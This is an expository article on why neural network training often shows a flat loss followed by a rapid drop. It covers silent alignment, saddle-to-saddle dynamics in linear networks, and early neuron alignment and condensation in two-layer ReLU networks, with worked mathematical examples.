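# Two-stage training in deep networks: a flat loss, then rapid feature growth, and whether the pattern is universal

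## What does it mean to say that a network trains in two stages?

A neural network trains in two stages when its error, or loss, hardly changes for a while and then falls fast. The flat stretch is a plateau, and the fall is a drop. Some runs have several plateaus, each followed by a drop.

A common explanation is that a network's weights, its adjustable numbers, start out very small and have little effect on the output. In a selection stage, they turn towards directions that suit the task, but the loss stays flat because the output is still close to zero. In a growth stage, the weights get larger along those directions, the output changes, and the loss drops. Mathematicians have proved versions of this for simple networks, but how far it carries over to large ones is an open question.

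### Weights, losses and directions

A neural network is a function built in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result on. The loss measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, averaged over a set of examples. Training loss uses the examples the network learns from, and validation loss uses examples kept out of training.

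Gradient descent lowers the loss $L$ by updating the network's weights $\theta$ in small steps, $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Theorists often study gradient flow, the limit of very small steps, which is described by the differential equation $\dot\theta = -\nabla L(\theta)$. Under gradient flow the loss changes at the rate $-\|\nabla L\|^2$, so a plateau is a stretch where the gradient is small and the weights move slowly.

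Slow movement can still change the direction of a weight vector a lot if the weights are tiny. For example, the weight vector (0.003, 0.004) has a magnitude, or length, of 0.005, and its direction is the vector divided by that length, (0.6, 0.8). Moving it by about 0.0045 to (0.005, 0) turns it by 53 degrees and leaves its length unchanged. A vector of length 5 would have to move a thousand times as far to turn by the same angle. This is why the initialisation scale, the typical size of the weights before training, matters so much in what follows.

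Small weights also keep the output small, especially in deep networks. In *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) put the initial output of a network with $L$ layers and homogeneous activation functions (doubling their input doubles their output, for example) at about $\sigma^L$, where $\sigma$ is the initialisation scale. Such a network has a saddle point where all weights are zero, because the gradient vanishes there but the loss decreases in some directions. A network with a small initialisation therefore starts near a saddle point and takes time to move away from it.

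A feature is something that the inner layers compute from the input, such as whether a sum of two binary digits produces a carry. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) note in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers still debate what counts as learning a feature, and agree only that the network's inner activations on a given input must at least change during training. In the simplest theories, a feature is a weight direction, but in experiments on transformers, the architecture behind large language models, it is often a quantity that a simple classifier can read off the activations. Evidence about one kind of feature does not necessarily apply to the other.

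Networks can also lower their loss while their internal features barely change. In this lazy regime, many tiny weight changes add up to a large change in output, while in the rich regime the features change substantially. Simon and colleagues show both regimes with the same small network of 200 hidden units, trained to imitate a network with three. When they multiply its output by 0.1, its weight vectors grow and cluster around the three target directions. When they multiply it by 30, the vectors barely move, but the loss still drops. Many papers divide the output by a richness parameter $\gamma$, so a large $\gamma$ forces more feature change.

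We can watch this happen through the neural tangent kernel, a matrix $K$ that measures, for each pair of examples, how much a training step on one changes the output on the other. The kernel stays almost fixed in the lazy regime but changes in the rich one. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan compare it with the vector of correct answers $y$ through the alignment $y^\top K y / (\|K\|_F |y|^2)$, where $\|K\|_F$ is the overall size of the matrix. Multiplying $K$ by a constant leaves the alignment unchanged, so it can rise only if the entries of $K$ change relative to one another.

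### Three separate claims

"The network trains in two stages" can mean any of the following, and evidence for one often passes for evidence for all of them.

- (a) The loss is flat and then drops.
- (b) Directions relevant to the task form while the loss is flat.
- (c) Growth in magnitude along those directions causes the drop.

*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2026) proves that all of them hold together in a network with two layers and no nonlinearity, which amounts to one matrix, the product of the two layers. As the initialisation scale $\rho$ shrinks to zero, the main directions of that matrix align with the task within a time that does not depend on $\rho$. This alignment is called silent because the loss stays at its starting value. The singular values, which are the strengths along those directions, move away from zero only after a time proportional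 to $\log(1/\rho)$, and then the loss falls. The gap between the two times grows slowly as $\rho$ shrinks. Even at $\rho = 10^{-8}$, the logarithm is only about 18. The proof also needs whitened inputs, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and a special starting point with one of the layers at zero.

Claim (a) fails whenever the loss falls steadily from the beginning, which happens in many runs. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, note that the same architecture can have a smooth exponential loss curve under a different initialisation. The task also matters. Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, trained transformers on ten problems, such as binary addition, and found a clear slow phase and fast phase in six of them, measured by the best validation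 loss at each compute budget. In one of the six, finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum, the phases were absent for lists of length 8 and appeared as the lists got longer. Claim (a) therefore can't be tested until it specifies the conditions under which it should hold.

It would count against (b) if a measure of direction stayed at its starting value throughout the plateau and moved only with the loss. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan saw the opposite in a two-layer network that learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones. On 1,000 whitened images, the alignment settled at around time 50, and the loss began to move at around time 300. The choice of measure needs care because a classifier may detect a feature even in an untrained network. Naidu, Wang and colleagues therefore ran the same classifiers on a copy of each model with random weights as a baseline.

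Directions can also form without any plateau. *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) found that freezing the deeper layers halfway through a run made a falling loss go flat, and unfreezing them made a flat loss fall. Alignment kept rising in both cases. A rising alignment curve is therefore good evidence of feature learning, but it does little to explain why the loss is flat.

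Claim (c) is the hardest to test. A network whose output starts near zero must grow to fit its targets, so almost any theory would predict larger weights during the drop. The claim adds something only if the directions were mostly in place before the drop. It would be weakened if the directions kept turning while the loss fell, or if the drop still happened when an experimenter held the magnitudes fixed. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan already show one limit to the claim, because on data that are not whitened the kernel has to change its directions while the loss is falling significantly.

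### Which loss is flat?

If every batch of examples is new, the training and validation losses are nearly equal. The network has never seen the batch when it makes its predictions, so the training loss is a noisy measurement of the validation loss. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) concluded that the average loss over the last few batches can replace a separate test. *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes* (2024) explains in terms of probability that fresh examples come from the true source of the data, so each step lowers, on average, the loss on that source. Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024) used a fresh batch at every step for this reason in *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*. At very large $\gamma$ they still saw a long plateau and then a drop, so this pattern does not require repeated data.

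Repeating the training data makes training and validation loss diverge. In the pretraining runs of *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), validation loss reached its minimum after roughly 9 to 14 passes through the data and then rose, while training loss kept falling. A flat training loss can also be misleading. In *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, Maleknia and Sato (2026) trained a network with two hidden units on 100 noisy examples for two million steps. After an early plateau, the network came close to the true function, where its training error flattened again. It then overfit, moving away from the true function to fit the noise. Without noise, the training error kept falling near the true function. Grokking, where validation performance jumps long after the network has memorised its training data, also depends on a gap between the two losses.

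### From why the loss stalls to what the network learns meanwhile

Plateaus are an old subject in the statistical physics of learning. In *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* (1995), Saad and Solla studied a "student" network that learns to imitate a "teacher" network from a stream of new examples. For very large inputs, they could describe the thousands of weights using a few overlaps between weight vectors and derive exact equations for how these overlaps change. When both networks had three hidden units, the student units soon became nearly interchangeable, each overlapping equally with all three teacher units, and the error stalled at about 0.02. The plateau ended when each student unit began to specialise in one teacher unit. For small learning rates, the plateau's length was inversely proportional to the rate. *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable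 On-line Learning* (2021) found that the length also grows in proportion to the number of student units.

The modern explanation does not fit this classic plateau well. The weights on the plateau are not especially small. The stalled solution is a fixed point, so lengthening the weight vectors without turning them does not reduce the loss to first order. The escape begins when each student vector turns towards one teacher vector and away from the others. In Saad and Solla's analysis, the vectors grow longer only later. Claim (a) is true of their network, but the order of events in (c) is wrong.

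Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, found a geometric source of plateaus. They started with a network at a critical point, where the gradient is zero, then copied one hidden unit and split its outgoing weight between the original and the copy in the proportions $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. For every value of $\lambda$, the larger network computes the same function and its gradient is still zero, so the single critical point becomes a line of critical points. Under some conditions, part of this line consists of local minima and the rest of saddle points, so training with one example at a time can drift along the minima until it reaches the saddle points and escapes. Zhang and colleagues extended the construction to convolutional and attention-based networks. They also found that the saddle points training visits in their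 examples come from other ways of embedding a small network in a large one, such as giving the extra unit zero weights.

Later research examined what happens inside the network while the loss is flat, starting with linear networks. As *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) recounts, Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that these networks learn the components of a task one after another, with plateaus and sharp transitions, and that in the simplest case each component follows a sigmoid curve. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan named silent alignment in 2021. Naidu, Wang and colleagues trace a parallel line of experiments back to Barak and colleagues (2022), who found that a measure of the weights improved steadily on a parity problem before validation performance did. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) reports that in small transformers the attention pattern,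 which sets the parts of the input each output draws on, improves gradually before the loss suddenly drops. Some researchers now suggest that such stage-like learning is universal.

### How the axes can make or hide a plateau

Suppose the loss after $t$ steps is $e^{-t/1000}$. This is exponential decay, which is fastest at the start and has no separate stages. The loss is 0.990 after 10 steps, 0.905 after 100, 0.368 after 1,000 and almost zero after 10,000. On a logarithmic time axis from 1 to 10,000, the first 100 steps take up half the width, so the curve looks like a plateau followed by a drop, but the plateau disappears on a linear axis.

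A linear time axis can just as easily hide a real plateau, since one that lasts 300 steps in a run of 100,000 takes up only 0.3% of the width. On a logarithmic loss axis that runs from 1 down to 0.00001, an early improvement from 1 to 0.9 covers less than 1% of the height and looks like no progress, while a late improvement from 0.0001 to 0.00001 covers a fifth of it.

Martin and colleagues plot the same simulations on two time scales, each of which makes a different event visible. In ordinary time, the alignment curves for different small values of $\rho$ overlap and the loss looks flat. When they divide time by $\log(1/\rho)$, the loss curves come together instead, and alignment is squeezed towards the left edge as $\rho$ shrinks. Some plots by Naidu and colleagues show computing budget rather than time on the horizontal axis, and each point is a separately trained model, although they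 found similar phases within single runs.

It is safer to compare speeds in ordinary training time. In the lazy regime, with squared error and gradient flow, the training loss is a constant plus a sum of decaying exponentials, so it falls fastest at the start. A training loss that falls slowly at first and then faster therefore rules out that regime, regardless of how the curve is plotted. In *On Multi-Stage Loss Dynamics in Neural Networks*, Chen, Luo and Wang (2024) prove theorems based on such a comparison. For two-layer networks with small initial weights, they show that the ratio of the average speed during the first descent to the average speed on the preceding plateau goes to infinity as the network gets wider.

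## How can smooth training produce a flat loss and then a sudden drop?

Gradient flow changes the weights smoothly and follows the same equation throughout training. It can still produce a flat loss followed by a fast fall because the layers of a network multiply one another, so how fast each weight learns depends on the others. Two weights are enough to show this.

### Two weights and one target

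Take a network with output $abx$, where $x$ is the input and $a$ and $b$ are the weights, and let the right answer be $sx$ for some positive number $s$. If the average of $x^2$ is 1, half the average squared error is $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(s - ab)^2$, and gradient flow gives

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s - ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s - ab).$$

The error $s - ab$ is large at the start, but each weight's update is proportional to the error times the other weight. If both weights are 0.001, each moves a thousand times more slowly than it would if its update were proportional to the error alone.

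Weights that start equal stay equal, and their product $p = ab$ then obeys

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p\,(s - p), \qquad p(t) = \frac{s}{1 + (s/p_0 - 1)\,e^{-2st}},$$

where $p_0$ is the starting product. This is a sigmoid, the S-shaped curve of a population that grows towards a limit. While $p$ is small it grows exponentially at the rate $2s$, but the loss hardly registers the growth. With $s = 1$, going from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ lowers the loss by less than 0.002%, whereas the same tenfold growth from 0.05 to 0.5 takes it from 90% of its starting value to 25%. The whole run, from $p_0 = 10^{-6}$, looks like this:

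| Time | Product $p$ | Loss, as a share of its starting value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.000055 | 99.99% |
| 4 | 0.0030 | 99.4% |
| 5 | 0.022 | 95.7% |
| 6 | 0.14 | 74.0% |
| 7 | 0.55 | 20.6% |
| 8 | 0.90 | 1.0% |

The product reaches half its final value at $t = \frac{1}{2s}\ln(s/p_0 - 1)$, which is about 6.9 here. Starting from $10^{-12}$ instead moves the halfway point to about 13.8, so a million-fold smaller start only doubles the wait. The rise from 10% to 90% takes $\ln(81)/(2s)$, or about 2.2, in both cases. Shrinking the initialisation therefore lengthens the plateau in proportion to the logarithm of $1/p_0$ but doesn't change the drop, which looks more sudden only because the plateau before it is longer. Dividing the output by a large richness parameter can also lengthen a plateau.

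A network with a single weight $w$ and output $wx$ has no plateau. Its weight follows $dw/dt = s - w$. With $s = 1$ and a start at $w = 0$, the loss falls fastest at the beginning and is down 86% by $t = 1$. Both networks start with the same error and differ only in whether weights are multiplied together.

In the two-weight network, the point $a = b = 0$ is a saddle point: the loss falls as the weights move away from it along $a = b$ and rises along $a = -b$. Close to the saddle, the sum $a + b$ grows as $e^{st}$ while the difference $a - b$ shrinks as $e^{-st}$, so small weights that start unequal soon become nearly equal. Assuming equal weights therefore loses little generality, except when $a$ is exactly $-b$ and the weights converge to the saddle.

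### A second mode

A single product can only grow or shrink, so we add a second pair of weights to give the network more than one direction to learn. The network now has two inputs and two outputs, $a_1b_1x_1$ and $a_2b_2x_2$, with target strengths 1 and 0.5. If the inputs are whitened, each pair, which we call a mode, follows its own copy of the equation above. All four weights start at $10^{-3}$.

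Early in training, the weights of the first mode grow as $e^{t}$, and those of the second, which is half as strong, grow as $e^{t/2}$. At these rates, weights that start at 0.001 would reach 1 in the first mode by $t \approx 6.9$, but only about 0.03 in the second, roughly thirty times smaller.

The pair $(a_1, a_2)$ can be treated as a weight vector that starts at 45 degrees, halfway between the two modes. At $t = 2$ it is about (0.0074, 0.0027), which is 20 degrees from the first mode and more than halfway there, while the loss has changed by about 0.01%. At $t = 4$ the angle is 8 degrees and the loss has fallen by about 0.5%.

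In this small network, the same exponential growth produces the selection stage, by turning the vector early, and the later drop in the loss. The angle depends on the ratio $a_2/a_1 = e^{-t/2}$, in which the starting size cancels out. The loss depends on the products themselves, so it drops later when the weights start smaller. If all the weights start at $10^{-6}$, the angles at $t = 2$ and $t = 4$ are the same as before, but the first drop moves from 6.9 to 13.8.

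When the first mode has been learned, about 20% of the loss remains. The network is now close to another saddle point, where one mode is finished and the other is still near zero, and the loss briefly flattens again. The second mode gets halfway at $t \approx 13.1$ and takes 4.4 time units to rise from 10% to 90%. Meanwhile, the weight vector turns back and ends at (1, 0.71), 35 degrees from the first mode. The direction that forms on the first plateau is therefore that of the strongest mode, not the final solution. In a task with several modes, claim (b) makes sense only for one mode at a time.

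### Modes in a full linear network

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved the general case in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), which they presented at a conference the following year. Suppose that a two-layer linear network computes $W_2W_1x$ and that the inputs are whitened. The loss then depends on the data only through the matrix $C$, the average of $yx^\top$ over the examples, which records how each output varies with each input. Like any matrix, $C$ has a singular value decomposition,

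$$C = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^\top,$$

in which the vectors $v_i$ are perpendicular to one another and so are the vectors $u_i$. Each term is a mode. It links a pattern across the inputs, $v_i$, to a pattern across the outputs, $u_i$, with a strength $s_i$ called the singular value.

If the two layers start aligned with these patterns, the loss splits into a sum of terms $\tfrac12(s_i - p_i)^2$, and each mode grows along its own sigmoid. Mode $i$ reaches half its final value at about $\frac{1}{2s_i}\ln(s_i/p_0)$, so the network learns the strongest modes first, and a mode half as strong takes roughly twice as long. When the strengths are far apart and the initial values are small, the loss falls in steps separated by flat stretches. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli also compared their formula with simulations started from small random weights and with tanh networks, and found similar curves.

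The lined-up start simplifies the mathematics but removes the selection stage, because every pattern points the right way from the beginning and only the strengths change. The solution therefore explains why the loss is flat and then falls, but it assumes claim (b).

Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, dropped that assumption and drew every weight independently at random. They proved that, as the initialisation scale goes to zero, the network leaves the origin along a path on which every layer has rank one, so each layer carries a single mode. The path leads to a saddle point where the network has learned one mode. The theorem requires one mode to be strictly stronger than the rest. Under that condition, the result holds with probability 1 for networks of up to three layers. For deeper networks, the proof guarantees only a probability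 of at least one half, because it does not rule out training getting stuck at a saddle.

They conjectured that training then moves from saddle to saddle, adding modes along the way, but proved only this opening step. In support, they trained a four-layer network to reconstruct a 10-by-10 matrix of rank three from some of its entries, and saw three plateaus. They also showed that a wide network starts close to a saddle if the variance of its initial weights shrinks faster than one over the width. If the variance shrinks more slowly, the network starts close to a global minimum and far from any saddle, and the loss falls exponentially.

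### The logarithm belongs to two small layers

With three weights in a row, all equal to $w$, the equation becomes $dw/dt = w^2(s - w^3)$. Early growth is no longer exponential, because the relative growth rate is proportional to $w$. The wait is now about $1/(s w_0)$. For $s = 1$ and $w_0 = 0.001$, that is about 1,000, compared with 6.9 for two weights. Making $w_0$ ten times smaller raises the wait to about 10,000, but with two weights it rises only to 9.2. The rise from 10% to 90% still takes about 2, so the loss drops about as fast as before, after a much longer plateau.

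The shape of the saddle at the origin explains the difference between two-layer and deeper networks. Jacot and colleagues note that with two layers, the loss near the origin curves downwards in some directions. In deeper networks, the gradient and the curvature are both zero at the origin, so the loss around it is even flatter.

In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese extended this rule to networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh. They gave the first $r$ layers small weights of size $\varepsilon$ and the remaining layers weights of ordinary size. The time to escape the first saddle does not depend on $\varepsilon$ when $r = 1$, grows as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ when $r = 2$, and grows as $\varepsilon^{-(r-2)}$ when $r$ is 3 or more. The escape time therefore depends on the number of small layers rather than the total depth, and giving a single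 layer weights of ordinary size can shorten it greatly. The result applies only if the target has some linear correlation with the inputs.

Rawal and DeWeese also found that a network with one output leaves this saddle only once, even if its target contains several nonlinear features. This is plausible given the linear case, where a network with one output has a $C$ with a single row and so a single mode, and its loss drops once when it is trained on whitened data.

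### Silent alignment

A network that starts from random weights has to find its directions, and Atanasov and colleagues worked out how long this takes. They studied a two-layer linear network with one output, $f(x) = a^\top W x$, and a target $s\,\beta\cdot x$, where $\beta$ is a vector of length 1. On whitened data, and while the output is close to zero, the weights obey

$$\frac{da}{dt} \approx s\,W\beta, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} \approx s\,a\beta^\top.$$

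The vector $a$ and the part of $W$ along the direction $\beta$ speed up each other's growth, and both grow as $e^{st}$. The rest of $W$ stays at its initial value. After a few multiples of $1/s$, the growing part of $W$ is larger than the rest, and nearly every hidden unit responds to $\beta$. This time does not depend on the initialisation scale $\sigma$, because $\sigma$ multiplies both parts equally. The output becomes comparable to the target only after a time of order $\frac{1}{s}\log(s/\sigma^2)$, so a smaller $\sigma$ lengthens the gap between the two times.

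The neural tangent kernel shows the same two stages. For this network it is $x^\top(W^\top W + |a|^2 I)\,x'$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and once $W$ has turned towards $\beta$ it becomes

$$K(x, x') \approx |a|^2\; x^\top(\beta\beta^\top + I)\,x'.$$

From then on only the factor $|a|^2$ changes, so the kernel grows without turning. It gives $\beta$ twice the weight of any other direction.

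An equation used by Shan and Bordelon (2021), in *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training*, makes it possible to compare the effects of turning and growing. For squared error, the loss falls at a rate proportional to $\Delta^\top K \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the vector of errors on the training examples. On the first plateau the outputs are near zero, so the errors are just the correct answers $y$ with the sign reversed, and

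$$\text{speed of the fall} \;\propto\; y^\top K y \;=\; \text{alignment} \times \|K\|_F \times |y|^2.$$

If the whitened data fill 100 dimensions, a kernel with no preferred direction has an alignment of $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.10$, and the finished kernel above has $2/\sqrt{103}$, or about 0.20. All the turning in the selection stage therefore only doubles the speed, and even perfect alignment would raise it only tenfold. Growth of the weights from 0.001 to 1 raises it about a millionfold, so in this model claim (c) is right about what ends the plateau. An alignment of 0.20 can also mean that the turning is complete, so a low value alone does not show that a network has failed to find its direction.

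Changes in the kernel's direction matter more when the weights do not start out tiny. Shan and Bordelon trained a ReLU network, which sets negative activations to zero, to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They compared it with a model whose kernel stayed fixed at its initial value. The network learned faster, even when they scaled the fixed kernel up to the size of the network's final kernel. The change in direction therefore sped up learning beyond what growth alone could do.

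### Tests in nonlinear networks

If a kernel stops changing direction while the loss is still flat, the trained network should make the same predictions as kernel regression with the final kernel. Kernel regression predicts from weighted similarities to the training examples, as measured by the kernel. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan used this as a second test, alongside the timing of the alignment curve. For the ReLU network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the predictions matched well with the final kernel but not with the initial one. They repeated the experiment on 1,000 whitened photographs from two classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and again the alignment levelled off before the loss fell.

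They also give a general reason to expect this outside linear networks. In an $L$-layer network whose weights start at scale $\sigma$, the features' relative rate of change is about $\sigma^{-L}$ times that of the loss. Silent alignment requires this fast early change, but the features must also stop turning before the loss falls. Several groups have since examined nonlinear networks directly. In the two-layer ReLU networks of *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026), the weight directions also settled well before the networks fitted their targets.

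The most realistic test used a Wide-ResNet, an image network with shortcuts between its layers, on 100 whitened CIFAR-10 images. The alignment had finished rising by the time the kernel began to grow noticeably, and the final kernel's predictions correlated strongly with the network's own. The result held over a range of depths.

This setting departs from the theory in two ways. First, Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan trained the network with Adam, which gives each weight its own step size. The kernel that governs learning under Adam includes those step sizes, but they measured the ordinary kernel. Second, not all the initial weights were small. They set the scale to 0.3 in the middle of the network but to 6.0 in the first layer, because small weights there made learning less stable and alignment worse. The experiment shows the predicted order of events in a practical architecture, but not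 that small weights throughout the network produced it.

Alignment and learning are also harder to separate in networks with more layers or several outputs. In a linear network with three or more layers, the alignment time and the learning time depend on $\sigma$ in the same way, so reducing $\sigma$ no longer separates them, though alignment still came first in simulations. With several modes, the slowest must align before the fastest is learned for the stages to stay separate. For two layers, this requires $1/s_{\min}$ to be much smaller than $\frac{1}{s_{\max}}\log(s_{\max}/\sigma^2)$. If the strengths range from 0.1 to 1, the logarithm must be well above 10, and $\sigma^2$ well below 0.00005. In deeper networks trained on all ten digits, Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan found that alignment did not clearly come before the fall in loss.

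### Why unwhitened data weaken the effect

Real inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the inputs. Early in training, the first layer turns towards $\Sigma\beta$ instead of $\beta$, because directions with more variance produce larger gradients. The solution still lies along $\beta$, so the weights later turn towards $\beta$ as the outputs grow and the loss falls.

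For example, suppose $\beta$ gives equal weight to two inputs with variances 4 and 1. The weights first turn towards (4, 1), which is 14 degrees from the axis of the first input, while the solution is at 45 degrees. They must turn the remaining 31 degrees during the drop.

Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan varied this effect gradually by partly whitening 1,000 CIFAR-10 images before training a two-layer ReLU network on them. The closer the data were to fully whitened, the sooner the alignment settled and the better the final kernel predicted what the network had learned. On less whitened images, the alignment kept changing while the loss fell. When the Wide-ResNet was trained on ordinary images, the loss also fell significantly before the alignment reached its final value. Silent alignment therefore depends partly on the data, and most published examples of it use data that researchers whitened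 first. The learned features were still useful on ordinary images, where the final kernel predicted much better than the initial one.

### Many modes at once

Two modes give two drops, but a large network may have hundreds of modes of similar strength. Martin and colleagues solved this case for a two-layer linear network $UV^\top x$ whose input, hidden and output dimensions all grow in proportion. Their parameter $\rho$ sets the size of the early products of weights, roughly as $p_0$ does in the two-weight example.

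In the limit of small $\rho$, a mode of strength $x$ has been amplified by about $e^{2xt}$ at any fixed time $t$. Its product is still tiny, of order $\rho e^{2xt}$, but the ratio between two modes of strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$ is $e^{2(x_1 - x_2)t}$, and this uneven growth turns the network's singular vectors towards those of $C$. The time this alignment takes does not grow as $\rho$ shrinks, but it can still be long. When a gap separates the modes of interest from weaker ones, the error in their directions shrinks exponentially, at a rate set by the gap. When the strengths form a continuous range with no gap, Martin and colleagues guarantee only that the error shrinks in proportion to $1/t$.

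To see when the loss falls, measure time in units of $\log(1/\rho)$ by writing $t = \tau\log(1/\rho)$. The size of a mode of strength $x$ is then

$$\rho\, e^{2xt} = \rho^{\,1 - 2x\tau}.$$

A mode with singular value $x$ below $1/(2\tau)$ vanishes as $\rho$ goes to zero, because the exponent is positive. When $x$ is above $1/(2\tau)$, the exponent is negative and the mode has already grown to its target. The threshold $1/(2\tau)$ falls during training, and each mode switches from absent to fully learned when the threshold passes its singular value. With $\rho = 10^{-8}$, modes with singular values 1, 0.5 and 0.25 appear at about $t = 9.2$, 18.4 and 36.8.

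For a fixed number of modes, this proves the full saddle-to-saddle sequence that Jacot and colleagues conjectured, though only for two layers and a special initialization. Between two switches, the network is at a saddle point of the loss, where it computes exactly the strongest modes of $C$.

With many modes, the steps merge into a continuous curve. The removable loss still left is the sum of the squares of the strengths below the threshold. Suppose the strengths are spread evenly between 0.35 and 2, a range Martin and colleagues use in one of their simulations. The loss stays flat until $\tau = 0.25$, when the threshold reaches 2. The removable loss then falls to 42% of its starting value at $\tau = 0.33$, to 12% at 0.5 and to 1% at 1. Only the first plateau remains, even though every mode still has its own delay and fast rise. A smooth curve after the first drop is therefore not evidence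 that the network learns its features smoothly.

In this model, training time limits the rank of what the network computes, because stopping early leaves out every mode below the threshold. The size of the hidden layer also limits the rank. If the layer has fewer units than $C$ has modes, the threshold stops before it reaches the weakest modes, and the network never learns them.

Because the gap between the stages grows so slowly, Martin and colleagues had to set $\rho$ to $10^{-40}$ when they compared the moving threshold with its theoretical limit in networks with 500 inputs. No one starts a practical network from weights that small, so the two stages should overlap in ordinary runs.

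### What the assumptions exclude

When the data are whitened, the single matrix $C$ determines the modes and their order before training begins. For general data, the evolution also depends on $\Sigma$, and Martin and colleagues expect that the order may then depend on the path training takes. They still expect the early alignment to occur, because the terms that contain $\Sigma$ separately from $C$ are negligible while the weights are tiny. This agrees with the early turn towards $\Sigma\beta$, the input direction of $C$ when the data are not whitened. The network later has to correct this direction.

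Martin and colleagues also use a special starting point. They set $U$ to zero and give $V$ perpendicular columns of equal length that span a random subspace of the inputs. This is less artificial than starting with the modes already in place, but people normally initialise both layers independently at random. It also requires fewer hidden units than inputs. With at least as many hidden units as inputs, the corresponding start has no preferred direction, so the first movement is along $C$. The singular vectors are then correct from the beginning and stay fixed. With a wide hidden layer, this model can therefore lose the selection stage but still show the plateau and the drop.

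Many calculations for linear networks assume balanced layers, in which the singular vectors of neighbouring weight matrices match. Under gradient flow, the imbalance between neighbouring layers of a linear network stays constant, so layers that start tiny remain nearly balanced as they grow. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found no such match at the start of training in larger networks. A weak match developed between the strongest singular vectors soon afterwards, then faded as training continued.

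Finally, real training takes finite steps. Martin and colleagues note that the saddle-to-saddle sequence still occurs when the steps are small, but that large steps can make the weights oscillate or lead training to a different solution. A learning rate chosen by watching the loss could also disturb the alignment stage, because the loss does not show that the directions are still moving.

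## How do nonlinear networks choose directions before their weights grow?

In a linear network, every hidden unit responds to all the data, and the matrix $C$ fixes the possible directions before training begins. A ReLU neuron outputs zero whenever the weighted sum of its inputs is negative, so it learns only from the examples that activate it, and those examples can change as its weight vector rotates. While the weights are tiny, however, the neurons barely affect each other's training, which makes the selection stage possible to analyse.

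### Early alignment, one neuron at a time

A two-layer ReLU network computes $h(x) = \sum_j a_j \max(0, w_j\cdot x)$, where neuron $j$ has input weights $w_j$ and an output weight $a_j$. With squared error on $n$ examples $(x_k, y_k)$, gradient flow gives

$$\frac{dw_j}{dt} = a_j D(w_j), \qquad \frac{da_j}{dt} = w_j\cdot D(w_j), \qquad D(w) = \frac1n \sum_{k:\; w\cdot x_k > 0} \big(y_k - h(x_k)\big)\,x_k.$$

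The other neurons affect these equations only through the output $h$. When the weights are near zero, $h$ is negligible, so $D(w)$ depends only on the labels and on which examples activate the neuron.

A neuron with a positive output weight turns towards $D$, and one with a negative output weight turns away from it. In *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2024) describe how the neurons end up close to extremal vectors, which are the critical directions of the function $\frac1n\sum_k y_k\max(0, w\cdot x_k)$. This function is the average product of the label and the neuron's activation.

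Suppose that the inputs are whitened, $x$ and $-x$ are equally likely, and the labels are $y = \beta\cdot x$ for a vector $\beta$ of length 1. Every neuron is active on half of the data, and with enough examples $D$ is $\beta/2$ whichever half that is. If a neuron starts at right angles to $\beta$ with $a = |w|$, its angle $\varphi$ to $\beta$ follows $\tan(\varphi/2) = e^{-t/2}$, and its magnitude grows by a factor of $\cosh(t/2)$. By $t = 6$, the angle has fallen to 6 degrees and the magnitude has grown tenfold. If $a$ and $|w|$ started at 0.001, they are now 0.01, and the neuron contributes only about 0.0001 to the output for each unit of input along $\beta$.

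Neurons with negative output weights turn towards $-\beta$ in the same way, so a layer whose neurons started in random directions ends up with two directions. This bunching is called condensation. According to Boursier and Flammarion, Maennel and colleagues argued in 2018 that typical tasks have only a few extremal vectors.

Boursier and Flammarion proved that the extremal vectors of a finite dataset come close to those of infinite data once the number of examples $n$ is somewhat larger than the input dimension $d$. They conjecture that the infinite-data vectors are few whenever a small network could have produced the labels. But if all the inputs are perpendicular to one another, which requires $n \le d$, there are on the order of $2^n$ extremal vectors, and many separate clusters can remain.

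### When condensation helps and when it traps

Neurons that activate on the same examples follow similar equations, so a wide network with a few clusters behaves like a narrow one. In Boursier and Flammarion's experiments, the clusters mostly lasted throughout training but occasionally split.

Having few directions helps when the details the network fails to fit are noise. Boursier and Flammarion proved this for labels that are a linear function of the input plus random noise. With small initial weights and on the order of $d^3\log d$ examples, the network converges to the difference of two ReLU neurons. Each neuron is the ordinary least-squares fit to one half of the data, so the network leaves most of the noise unfitted, even if it has enough neurons to fit every noisy label exactly. The proof requires inputs that lie away from the boundary between the two halves, a condition they call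 quite restrictive.

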